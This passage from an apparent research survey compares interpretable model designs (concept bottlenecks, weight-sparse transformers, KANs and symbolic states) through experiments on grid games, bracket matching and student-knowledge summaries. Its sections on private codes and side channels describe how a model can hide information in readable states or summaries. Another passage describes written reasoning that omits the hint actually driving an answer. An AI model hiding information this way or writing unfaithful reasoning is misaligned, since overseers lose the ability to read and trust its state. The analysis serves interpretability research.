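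This was enough for the encoder to identify the concepts almost perfectly, even with only 50 recorded games. Andreoni and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections and equals 1 when there are none. Their model scored 1.00 with 3,200 games and 0.98 with 50. They also adapted an earlier design, NeSy-MM, and gave it the same rules and labels, but it scored 0.78 with 3,200 games. The result therefore depends on how the encoder is trained as well as on the rules.

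The researchers also compared the symbolic model's planning with that of LeWorldModel, a neural model that has to learn how the game works. The symbolic model planned up to 40 actions from the first image alone and solved 96.3% of the hardest games. They then changed the door so that it opened and closed repeatedly and rewrote the rules to match, without retraining the encoder. The symbolic model solved 94.9% of the new games and LeWorldModel solved 7.2%, even though LeWorldModel got a new image every five actions.

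The door test mostly shows the value of having the correct rules, because LeWorldModel had no information that the door had changed. Comparing the two models' internal states is more informative. On single images, a linear probe could recover the concepts from LeWorldModel's state as accurately as from the symbolic model's. After forty imagined steps, the F1 score for the agent and the door had fallen to 0.86 for LeWorldModel but remained at 1.00 for the symbolic model. Applying exact rules to a correct state avoids the small errors that build up when a network repeatedly applies learned rules.

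Andreoni and colleagues list the assumptions that make this possible: complete rules, no randomness, and a single image that shows everything relevant. Few practical problems meet all three. They warn that if the rules are incomplete, the encoder might satisfy them while giving concepts the wrong meanings.

| System | Encoder | State | Rules | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apperception Engine | None | Readable, some invented items | Learned and readable | Discrete readings |
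| Latplan | Neural | Yes-or-no facts without names | Learned lists of changes | Pairs of images |
| Discrete algorithmic reasoner | Simple, for graph data | Named | Learned, checked case by case | Correct state at each step |
| SCoBots | Neural, or a correct list | Named, little memory | Readable rules for actions | Relations and rewards |
| Concept-grounded world model | Neural | Named, degrees of truth | Written by people | All rules, a few labels per game |

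None of these systems learns named facts and readable update rules from images by itself. In the systems whose facts have familiar names, people supply the names, the rules or the correct states.

### Learning through a choice

This is partly because discrete states are difficult to train. Suppose a network calculates a score for "the door is locked" and records the fact if the score is above 0. Scores of 0.3 and 0.31 both give "locked", so training has no slope to follow, as with the on-off switches used to prune sparse transformers. At exactly 0 the output jumps, and the slope is undefined.

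One common workaround is to make the choice gradual at first. The model divides each option's score by a number called the temperature, then uses a softmax to turn the results into shares. With two options scored 2 and 1, the first gets 58% at a temperature of 3, 73% at 1 and 99.995% at 0.1. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it until one option gets nearly the whole share. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 and added random noise to the scores so that training would try different options.

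The gradient weakens as the choice becomes firmer. Raising the first score from 2 to 2.1 adds 1.9 percentage points to its share at a temperature of 1, but only 0.003 points at a temperature of 0.1. If the temperature falls too fast, the model gets stuck with choices it made before it had learned much. Lorello and Lippi note that results are sensitive to the starting temperature and how it falls.

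Straight-through estimation keeps the firm choice when the model runs but calculates the gradient as if the score had passed through unchanged. This gives training a direction to follow, though it is sometimes wrong. For example, if the score for "locked" falls from 8 to 7, the recorded fact stays the same, but the method calculates the gradient as if the output had changed.

Some systems avoid the need for a gradient through a discrete choice. A network can learn each choice directly if it is given the correct state at every step, as in the graph experiments. SCoBots train an ordinary network and then convert it into rules, which only approximate what the network learned. NeSy-MM samples 100 possible states and makes those that agree with the rules and labels more likely, but this gives noisier updates.

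Andreoni and colleagues use degrees of truth, which have a gradient but can satisfy a rule in the wrong way. Take the rule "if the agent moves right and stays where it is, there is a wall to its right". Let a be the degree of truth of the "if" part and b that of the wall. The rule's degree of truth is

1 − a + ab

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 0.28. The encoder can raise it to 1 by recognising the wall, so that b = 1, or by failing to detect the agent, so that a = 0. An encoder that never detects an agent therefore satisfies the rule everywhere.

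To prevent this, the researchers block the gradient to the "if" part, so the rule can change only the value for the wall. They also encourage undecided values early in training, so that facts don't settle at 0 or 1 too soon. Without the block, the F1 score in the hardest game fell from 1.00 to 0.25, and without the encouragement it fell to 0.63. So a model with a readable design and correct rules can still learn false facts if they are an easy way to satisfy the rules.

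### Private codes and side channels

A small state strictly limits how much a model can remember. Twenty yes-or-no facts hold at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million situations but too few to hold a hidden page of text. A vector of 512 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 8,192 bits.

A model trained only to predict well can still use those 20 bits as a private code. Suppose that, in the game with the locked door, opening the door uses up the key, so `has(key)` and an unlocked door never occur together. The model could use that spare combination to record that there is lava nearby. Its predictions might be excellent, but anyone who read the state would believe that the agent still had a key. As with leakage in a concept layer, later parts of the model would get information that the label doesn't describe, but here rounding wouldn't remove it.

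How a designer writes the facts affects how much room there is for such codes. An agent's position on an 8 by 8 grid takes 6 bits, since there are 64 cells. A separate yes-or-no fact for every cell takes 64 bits, and almost all combinations put the agent in several places or none. The world model of Andreoni and colleagues includes a rule that the agent is in exactly one cell, and training penalizes combinations that break it. But no such rule can prevent a model from consistently using one legal state to mean another.

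Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found something close to a private code when they trained their model on only the final answers for breadth-first search, without the correct states. Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from a starting node, and two node states and two edge states are enough for a correct solution. None of the trained models was perfect, so the researchers examined how the best ones used their states.

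A model with k node states tended to use them to number the nodes by distance from the start. This worked for roughly the first k layers of the graph and failed beyond them. The states had a consistent meaning, but it differed from the one in the textbook algorithm, and the researchers had to reverse-engineer it. They recommend using as few states as possible. A model with only two node states can't number the layers this way, so if it succeeds on varied enough graphs, it must have learned a rule that works for any size.

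Degrees of truth leave more room for extra information than true-or-false facts do, as the values for "black wings" did. Twenty such values stored as sixteen-bit numbers could hold 320 bits, while twenty true-or-false facts hold only 20. This seems less of a risk in the world model because its update rules are fixed and can't learn to decode the extra information. Its high F1 scores don't rule out extra information, though, since F1 compares only yes-or-no answers.

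A side channel removes the limit. If the predictor receives 512 continuous numbers of 16 bits each as well as 20 facts, the total capacity is 8,212 bits, of which people can read 20. Lorello and Lippi explain that the model may then learn to use the numbers and discard what comes from the facts, because the gradient passes through the continuous numbers but not through the discrete choice.

The limit also applies only to what a model carries forward, not to the millions of bits in each new image. A neural encoder is as opaque here as it is in a concept bottleneck model.

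### Text as the state

Sentences are discrete and readable, and can express things that a fixed list of facts leaves out. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) represents the state of a student's knowledge as a written summary. One language model reads the student's past answers and writes the summary. Another receives only the summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly.

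The summary covers a single test or lesson, and the method assumes that the student's knowledge doesn't change during it. The model writes the summary once rather than after each answer, so the method is a text bottleneck without the step-by-step update in the definition.

The researchers tested it on simulated students with known skills and misconceptions, and on real students from Eedi, a mathematics platform. The table compares the language model's predictions from the summary with its predictions from the full list of answers.

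| Language model | Simulated, full answers | Simulated, summary | Eedi, full answers | Eedi, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 87% | 71% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 79% | 58% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 65% | 65% | 58% |

Berthon and van der Schaar report that accuracy typically stays within 2% of direct prediction and is often higher. This summary is a little generous, because five of the 14 comparisons in their full results show a loss of at least three percentage points. Gemma's large gain probably comes from the extra work of summarizing what the student knew. The researchers asked the models to predict without reasoning in writing, so writing the summary was their only chance to work this out before answering.

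On the Eedi data, always predicting "correct" would probably do about as well as GPT-5 with a summary, because the students answered about 68% of questions correctly on average. The simulated students are a better test, because they got only 55% right.

They also have a true description to compare with the summary. One student had mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but failed at division, made mistakes with the number 6 and with negative numbers, and forgot to carry when adding. The summary correctly noted the trouble with division, negative numbers and multiplying by 6. But it wrongly listed subtraction and multiplying by 7 as weaknesses, and it described the student as excellent at addition. A teacher could use most of this but couldn't tell which parts were wrong.

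Writing the summary is harder than making predictions from it. GPT-4o's predictions were 98% accurate when it received a perfect description of each simulated student, compared with 80% when it used its own summaries. The researchers then trained a Gemma model to write better summaries, rewarding it when a second Gemma model made accurate predictions from them. The summaries became more accurate overall but not significantly better at detecting misconceptions, even though the ability to describe misconceptions is the main advantage of text over a list of scores.

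A model could hide information in a summary through its choice of words or their order, since 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold up to about 1,660 bits. Berthon and van der Schaar reduced this risk by keeping the second model fixed while they trained the first. This kept the two models from developing a private code together, although the first could still learn wording that happened to influence the second. Teachers can also intervene on the state by editing a summary before the second model uses it.

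Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text usually isn't a bottleneck, because the model can still use the original question and its internal activations when it produces the answer. For example, if a question includes a hint that the answer is C, the model might choose C because of the hint and write a plausible calculation that never mentions it. A simple check is to change a number in the written steps. If the answer never changes, the calculation probably had little effect on it. Even if the answer does change, the model may also have used information that it didn't write down.

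## The four designs compared

A model that completes Python code must predict whether a list closes with `]` or `]]`. Each of the four designs would make a different part of this prediction readable. Researchers have traced the weight-sparse version in a trained model, but the other three below are illustrations with made-up numbers.

### One bracket or two

A concept bottleneck model might have a unit called "nested" and compute

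score for `]]` = 8 × nested − 4

Suppose the encoder returns 0.95 for `[[5, 3`. The score is 3.6, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 97%. Setting the unit to 0 lowers the probability to 2%. A reader can see that the model treats the list as nested, but not how the encoder computed the 0.95.

The circuit that Leo Gao and colleagues traced shows the model's method. The model averages the opening brackets so far, then applies a threshold. But the circuit's units had no labels, so researchers had to work out what they represented.

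A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) could take as inputs the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. Two straight-line curves and a sum would give the difference, and a third curve, rising steeply between 1 and 2, would determine the answer. For `[[1, 2], [5, 3`, the counts are 3 and 1, so the difference is 2 and the model would output `]]`. A plot of the third curve would show where the answer changes, but another component would have to count the brackets.

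A symbolic state could hold the count as one whole number, the depth, which rises by 1 at every `[` and falls by 1 at every `]`. On the same list, the depth goes from 1 to 2, back to 1 and up to 2 again, so the predictor chooses `]]`.

These methods would not all fail on the same inputs.

| Design | What a reader sees | Flat list after a stray `[` in a comment | Very long nested list | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
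| Concept bottleneck | nested = 0.95 | Depends on the encoder | Depends on the encoder | Illustration |
| Weight-sparse transformer | An average and a threshold | Wrong | Wrong | Traced in a trained model |
| KAN | A curve that rises between 1 and 2 | Wrong | Right | Illustration |
| Symbolic state | depth = 2 | Wrong | Right | Illustration |

All three methods that a reader can follow get the comment wrong, but readability lets people predict where a method will fail. The symbolic version is also easy to repair by adding a fact called `in_comment` and ignoring brackets while it is true. In the concept model, someone could correct "nested" for one prompt but wouldn't know what to change in the encoder to prevent the next mistake.

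Readable units can also appear in ordinary networks. Barez and colleagues note that in 2015 researchers found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked brackets, although nobody had designed them to. The four designs are meant to produce readable units more reliably.

### The same questions for all four

| | Concept bottleneck | Weight-sparse transformer | KAN | Symbolic state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
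| What the design constrains | One layer | The connections | The functions | The memory between steps |
| What people can read | Concept values and their effect on the answer | Which units affect which | The curve on every edge | The current facts, and sometimes the update rules |
| Who supplies the meaning | People or other models, usually before training | Researchers, after training | The user, starting from named inputs | Mostly people, through names, rules or correct states |
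| What stays opaque | The encoder | Large circuits and units with unclear roles | Unnamed middle nodes | The encoder, and the update rule if it is a large network |
| Accuracy cost | From none to 18 percentage points on images | Can match a dense model if given far more compute | None on many formulas, but worse on images and audio | 2 and 38.5 points of game score in two Atari games |
| Compute cost | Small for the layer, but labels can be expensive | 100 to 1,000 times | Training 1.36 to 100 times slower | No general figure |
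| Largest scale shown | 8 billion weights, with a side channel | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 884,736 curves in a small language model | 810 values in a grid game |
| How researchers tested readability | Interventions, leakage scores, meaningless concepts, user ratings | Ablation, and predicted errors in the full model | Recovery of formulas they already knew | Comparison with correct states, and checks of every case |

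The accuracy figures come from different tasks and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The scale figures include large parts of the models that nobody has interpreted.

Concept names that come from other models need their own tests. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models of the kind researchers use to label concepts automatically. Each model ranked progressively redder copies of a handwritten digit by redness. The models mostly disagreed with one another and were often wrong, and two of them could change their answer when the images swapped places. Matching each image to reference images of known redness fixed one model's ranking completely, without retraining, so its encoder already had the necessary information. This was a small test of one colour, but "red" is a much simpler concept than most in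 a bottleneck.

### Whether readability must cost accuracy

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), she and her colleagues later argued that readable models can match or beat opaque ones in many such applications. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the more conventional view that more explainable models are generally less accurate.

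The 2026 surveys mostly report a trade-off between interpretability and performance. Knab and colleagues call it persistent, and Barez and colleagues describe one in weight-sparse transformers that improves with model size. Gao and colleagues, who survey language models, write that the two need not exclude each other, but that interpretable designs may still limit what a model can learn in practice.

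Part of this disagreement disappears once we separate what is unavoidable from what usually happens. Barbiero and colleagues state the unavoidable part as

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Here Y is the correct answer, Z is everything the model receives, C is the concepts and Ŷ is the readable model's prediction. Each I measures, in bits, how much information one quantity contains about another. The concepts can't contain more information about the answer than the input they came from does, and the prediction can't contain more than the concepts do.

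Suppose lists are one, two or three levels deep, equally often, and the model must close all the levels. The correct answer then has 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A concept that records only whether the list is nested supplies 0.92 bits, and a predictor that uses only this concept can be right at most two thirds of the time. A concept that records the depth supplies all 1.58 bits, so using it doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Accuracy therefore has to fall only when the readable part omits something the task needs, or when the predictor is too simple to use the information it contains. Knab and colleagues make the same point about incomplete concept lists.

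The inequality describes the best possible model, which training may not find, so a constraint can help when training data is limited, as it did in Koh and colleagues' work on knee X-rays.

#### Tables and language

In a table of patient records, columns such as age and blood pressure already have names, so a readable model can use them directly as concepts. A model that works with pixels or tokens first has to turn them into something a person would recognise, and each design does that imperfectly or leaves it to an opaque encoder. *Transparent AI* similarly predicts a larger gap for high-dimensional data and complicated relationships than for simple, well-understood ones.

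Even on simpler data the results are mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque combinations of models were only slightly more accurate than readable ones. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that the supposedly interpretable models weren't inherently more explainable.

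*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared an opaque model with a generalized additive model. The opaque model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, and the additive model did so 90.0% of the time. The researchers also built predictors from post-hoc explanations of the opaque model, and the one based on SHAP, the best-known method, scored 89.5% on the same measure. They conclude that an accurate opaque model with explanations works well, because it keeps the extra accuracy and its explanations convey nearly as much about the task as the additive model does.

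This is fair evidence that using the additive model reduced accuracy somewhat. It is weaker evidence for relying on the explanations, since a predictor can match a model's outputs without following the same steps. Anyone who needs to know exactly how the model reached a decision may still prefer the additive model, even if it means losing 1.7 points.

#### Different baselines and measures

The size of an interpretable model's disadvantage also depends on what researchers hold equal. Koh and colleagues' best bird model was further behind a network that had also learned from the concept labels than behind one that had not, and KANs lost most of their lead on formulas at equal compute. A weight-sparse transformer can have the same loss as a dense one, but its disadvantage is then the extra compute it needs.

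Interpretability is even harder to measure. *Improving Explanations* (2026) reports an argument that the trade-off is sound in theory but rarely observed, largely because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. Which model looks more readable depends on whether one counts edges or concepts. Neither count shows whether a person understood the model, and Gao and colleagues warn that such structural measures don't reliably reflect human interpretability.

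Whether Steerling-8B must lose accuracy to become interpretable depends on how interpretability is measured. Barbiero and colleagues left out the unlabelled concepts in its concept layer and estimated how much its predictions depended on the labelled ones. About 500 of the roughly 33,000 labelled concepts accounted for almost all of this dependence, which they regard as good evidence that the labelled concepts matter. But they also say that 500 is too many for a person to inspect easily, and the predictions became worse when they kept only the 16 most active. The test doesn't measure how much the unlabelled concepts contribute, because it excluded them.

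#### An artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues nonetheless claim that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". They propose a readable predictor with a side channel that satisfies two conditions. First, the side channel can't affect the readable part during training, so that part learns exactly what it would have learned alone. Second, changing a concept should change the output by the same amount whether the side channel is on or off.

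They tested this with small language models that all used the same GPT-2 design, simple stories and 623 concepts. Without a side channel, the concept model's perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a side channel closed most of the gap, and the new design came closest to the ordinary model. Changing a concept in the new design had about two thirds as much effect as in the model without a side channel, compared with one third when the side channel was unrestricted. The effect was weakest in a small model built like Steerling, but the researchers had to intervene on that model differently, through its early layers.

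The new models narrowed the gap with ordinary ones but did not close it, although the abstract describes them as matching ordinary models without any compromise on interpretability. With the side channel switched off, the new design's perplexity was about as bad as the plain concept model's, so most of the improvement came from that channel, which nobody can read.

The two conditions don't limit how large that part is. Suppose the side channel adds 20 to the bracket score, 8 × nested − 4. Changing "nested" from 1 to 0 still lowers the total by exactly 8, but only from 24 to 16, and the model chooses `]]` either way. The design improves on an unrestricted side channel because people can extract the readable part and know that it hasn't been distorted. It lets users see both sides of the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

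### What a common test would need

No benchmark appears to cover all four designs. Most experiments compare a readable model with an ordinary one, or compare several variants of the same design. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse transformers and KANs in one table, but they describe each one's benefits and limitations rather than scoring both on the same measure.

Barbiero and colleagues rate dozens of methods on the same three criteria: whether a model uses concepts as people do, whether its output depends only on those concepts, and whether it combines them in a form people can follow. Standard concept bottlenecks meet the last two by design and are trained to meet the first. DeepProbLog, which passes a neural network's outputs to a logic program, also meets the last two. Weight-sparse transformers meet none of them, because sparsity constrains how a model computes but not what its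 parts mean.

These ratings are useful for finding gaps in a design, but they are based mainly on the design's structure, not on tests of trained models. The criteria also favour models built around concepts. A physicist who wants a formula, or an engineer tracing a fault, might reasonably choose other criteria.

The bracket task would be a good start for a shared test because the correct depth is known at every token. Researchers should train all the models on the same code and compare each with dense baselines matched for compute and any extra labels. They would then need to check the whole model, without pruning it or switching off any side channel. Testing each method on meaningless concepts and nonsense tasks would show how easily it produces a convincing but empty explanation.

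The test should also check whether people who see a model's readable parts can predict its answers. Suppose they are given 100 new bracket prompts, half of which the model gets wrong. Someone who just solves the problems correctly will match the model on 50, while someone who understands that the model averages brackets should do much better, because they can predict its mistakes on long lists. Barbiero and colleagues likewise suggest user studies to check claims that people can predict or control a model on unfamiliar inputs.

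For natural language, Korznikov and colleagues have released all their models with sparse activations so that researchers can compare methods against known neurons. This would help test whether a method finds the right units, but it wouldn't show what those units mean. A concept bottleneck or symbolic state would still need correct labels for the stories.

### Designs that combine the constraints

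Some combinations already exist. The post-hoc and label-free concept bottlenecks have sparse predictors. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the linear predictor with a single KAN layer. For each possible answer, the layer adds up one curve per concept, so the predictor is a generalized additive model whose inputs are concepts.

The curves are meant to reduce leakage. Suppose a concept records the depth of a list, and the question is whether the depth is exactly 2. A linear score can't be high at 2 and low at both 1 and 3. If the two parts train together, the encoder can learn to output false depths that make the linear score work, such as 3 for every list of depth 2 and 1 for all the others. A curve with a peak at 2 gives the right answer from the true depth, so training is less likely to make the encoder distort it.

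But a flexible curve can also exploit leakage. For example, it could separate the two species with black wings by rising sharply between 0.91 and 0.97. The design therefore penalizes a concept's value for carrying either more or less information about the answer than the recorded concept does.

The researchers report that their model had the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and low leakage among those they compared. On their news dataset, which pairs articles with photographs, a concept model with an ordinary linear predictor already got 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for an unrestricted model, so accuracy was not the main problem. The encoder is still opaque in either version.

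*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) combines a bottleneck with sparse activations in a transformer about the size of GPT-2. The bottleneck represents the model's activations using a few features from a very large set. Storing a separate set for every layer takes a lot of memory, so the design generates the features from an algebraic pattern. This representation is part of the model's own computation, unlike the output of a sparse autoencoder, but people would still have to find out what the features mean.

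### The place of symbolic state

A symbolic state makes a model's memory readable because its items have names that people can test. None of the other three designs does this by itself. In a language model with a concept layer, the earlier layers still carry information from token to token as unnamed numbers. The bracket circuit in the weight-sparse transformer keeps its average in an unnamed channel, and the middle nodes of a deep KAN are also unnamed.

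The encoder stays opaque, and so does the update rule if it is a large network. A concept bottleneck is the obvious choice for the encoder, with the facts in the state as its concepts. The world model of Andreoni and colleagues is close to this. Another option is a codebook, which approximates each hidden state with a few vectors from a learned list. Gao and colleagues describe it as a discrete bottleneck that needs no labels, but researchers have to name the vectors afterwards, and the published tests used fairly small language models.

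For the update rule, a KAN would suit quantities such as depth or position. The rule for the bracket counter needs only two curves:

new depth = φ₁(depth) + φ₂(token)

The first curve is a straight line that leaves the depth unchanged. The second gives +1 for `[`, −1 for `]` and 0 for anything else. Ignoring brackets in comments is harder, because a bracket's effect then depends on whether it is inside a comment. A single KAN layer can't represent this interaction, but a multiplication node could multiply φ₂(token) by 0 inside a comment and by 1 elsewhere.

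Sparse connections would suit yes-or-no facts. If a fact depends on four others, people can check its update rule in all 16 cases. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million cases, and a dense rule over the grid game's 810 values would be impossible to check this way. Barez and colleagues describe a related world model, SPARTAN, which represents a scene as objects and limits attention between them. Training keeps it performing as well as a dense model. Limiting attention could make it easier to see which objects affect one another, but the properties involved would still be unlabeled.

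Researchers in the 1990s instead started with trained recurrent networks. They grouped each network's hidden activations into discrete states and described the network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. For lists no more than two levels deep, three states would be enough: outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested one. This is post-hoc interpretation, since the network keeps using its original activations and may not follow the automaton exactly.

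Adding a counter to a transformer would not necessarily give it a symbolic state either. Attention lets the model look back at every earlier bracket, so it could keep a perfect record of the depth in the counter and never use it. Written reasoning has the same weakness. Barbiero and colleagues measured how much the predictions of the language model Qwen2.5 depended on its written reasoning, on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none), and the scores were consistently above 0.8. This evidence is indirect because the measure uses the effects of very small changes inside the model. A designer would have to block the model's access to earlier tokens to make it rely on the counter, and the model would then lose everything about those tokens that the state doesn't record.
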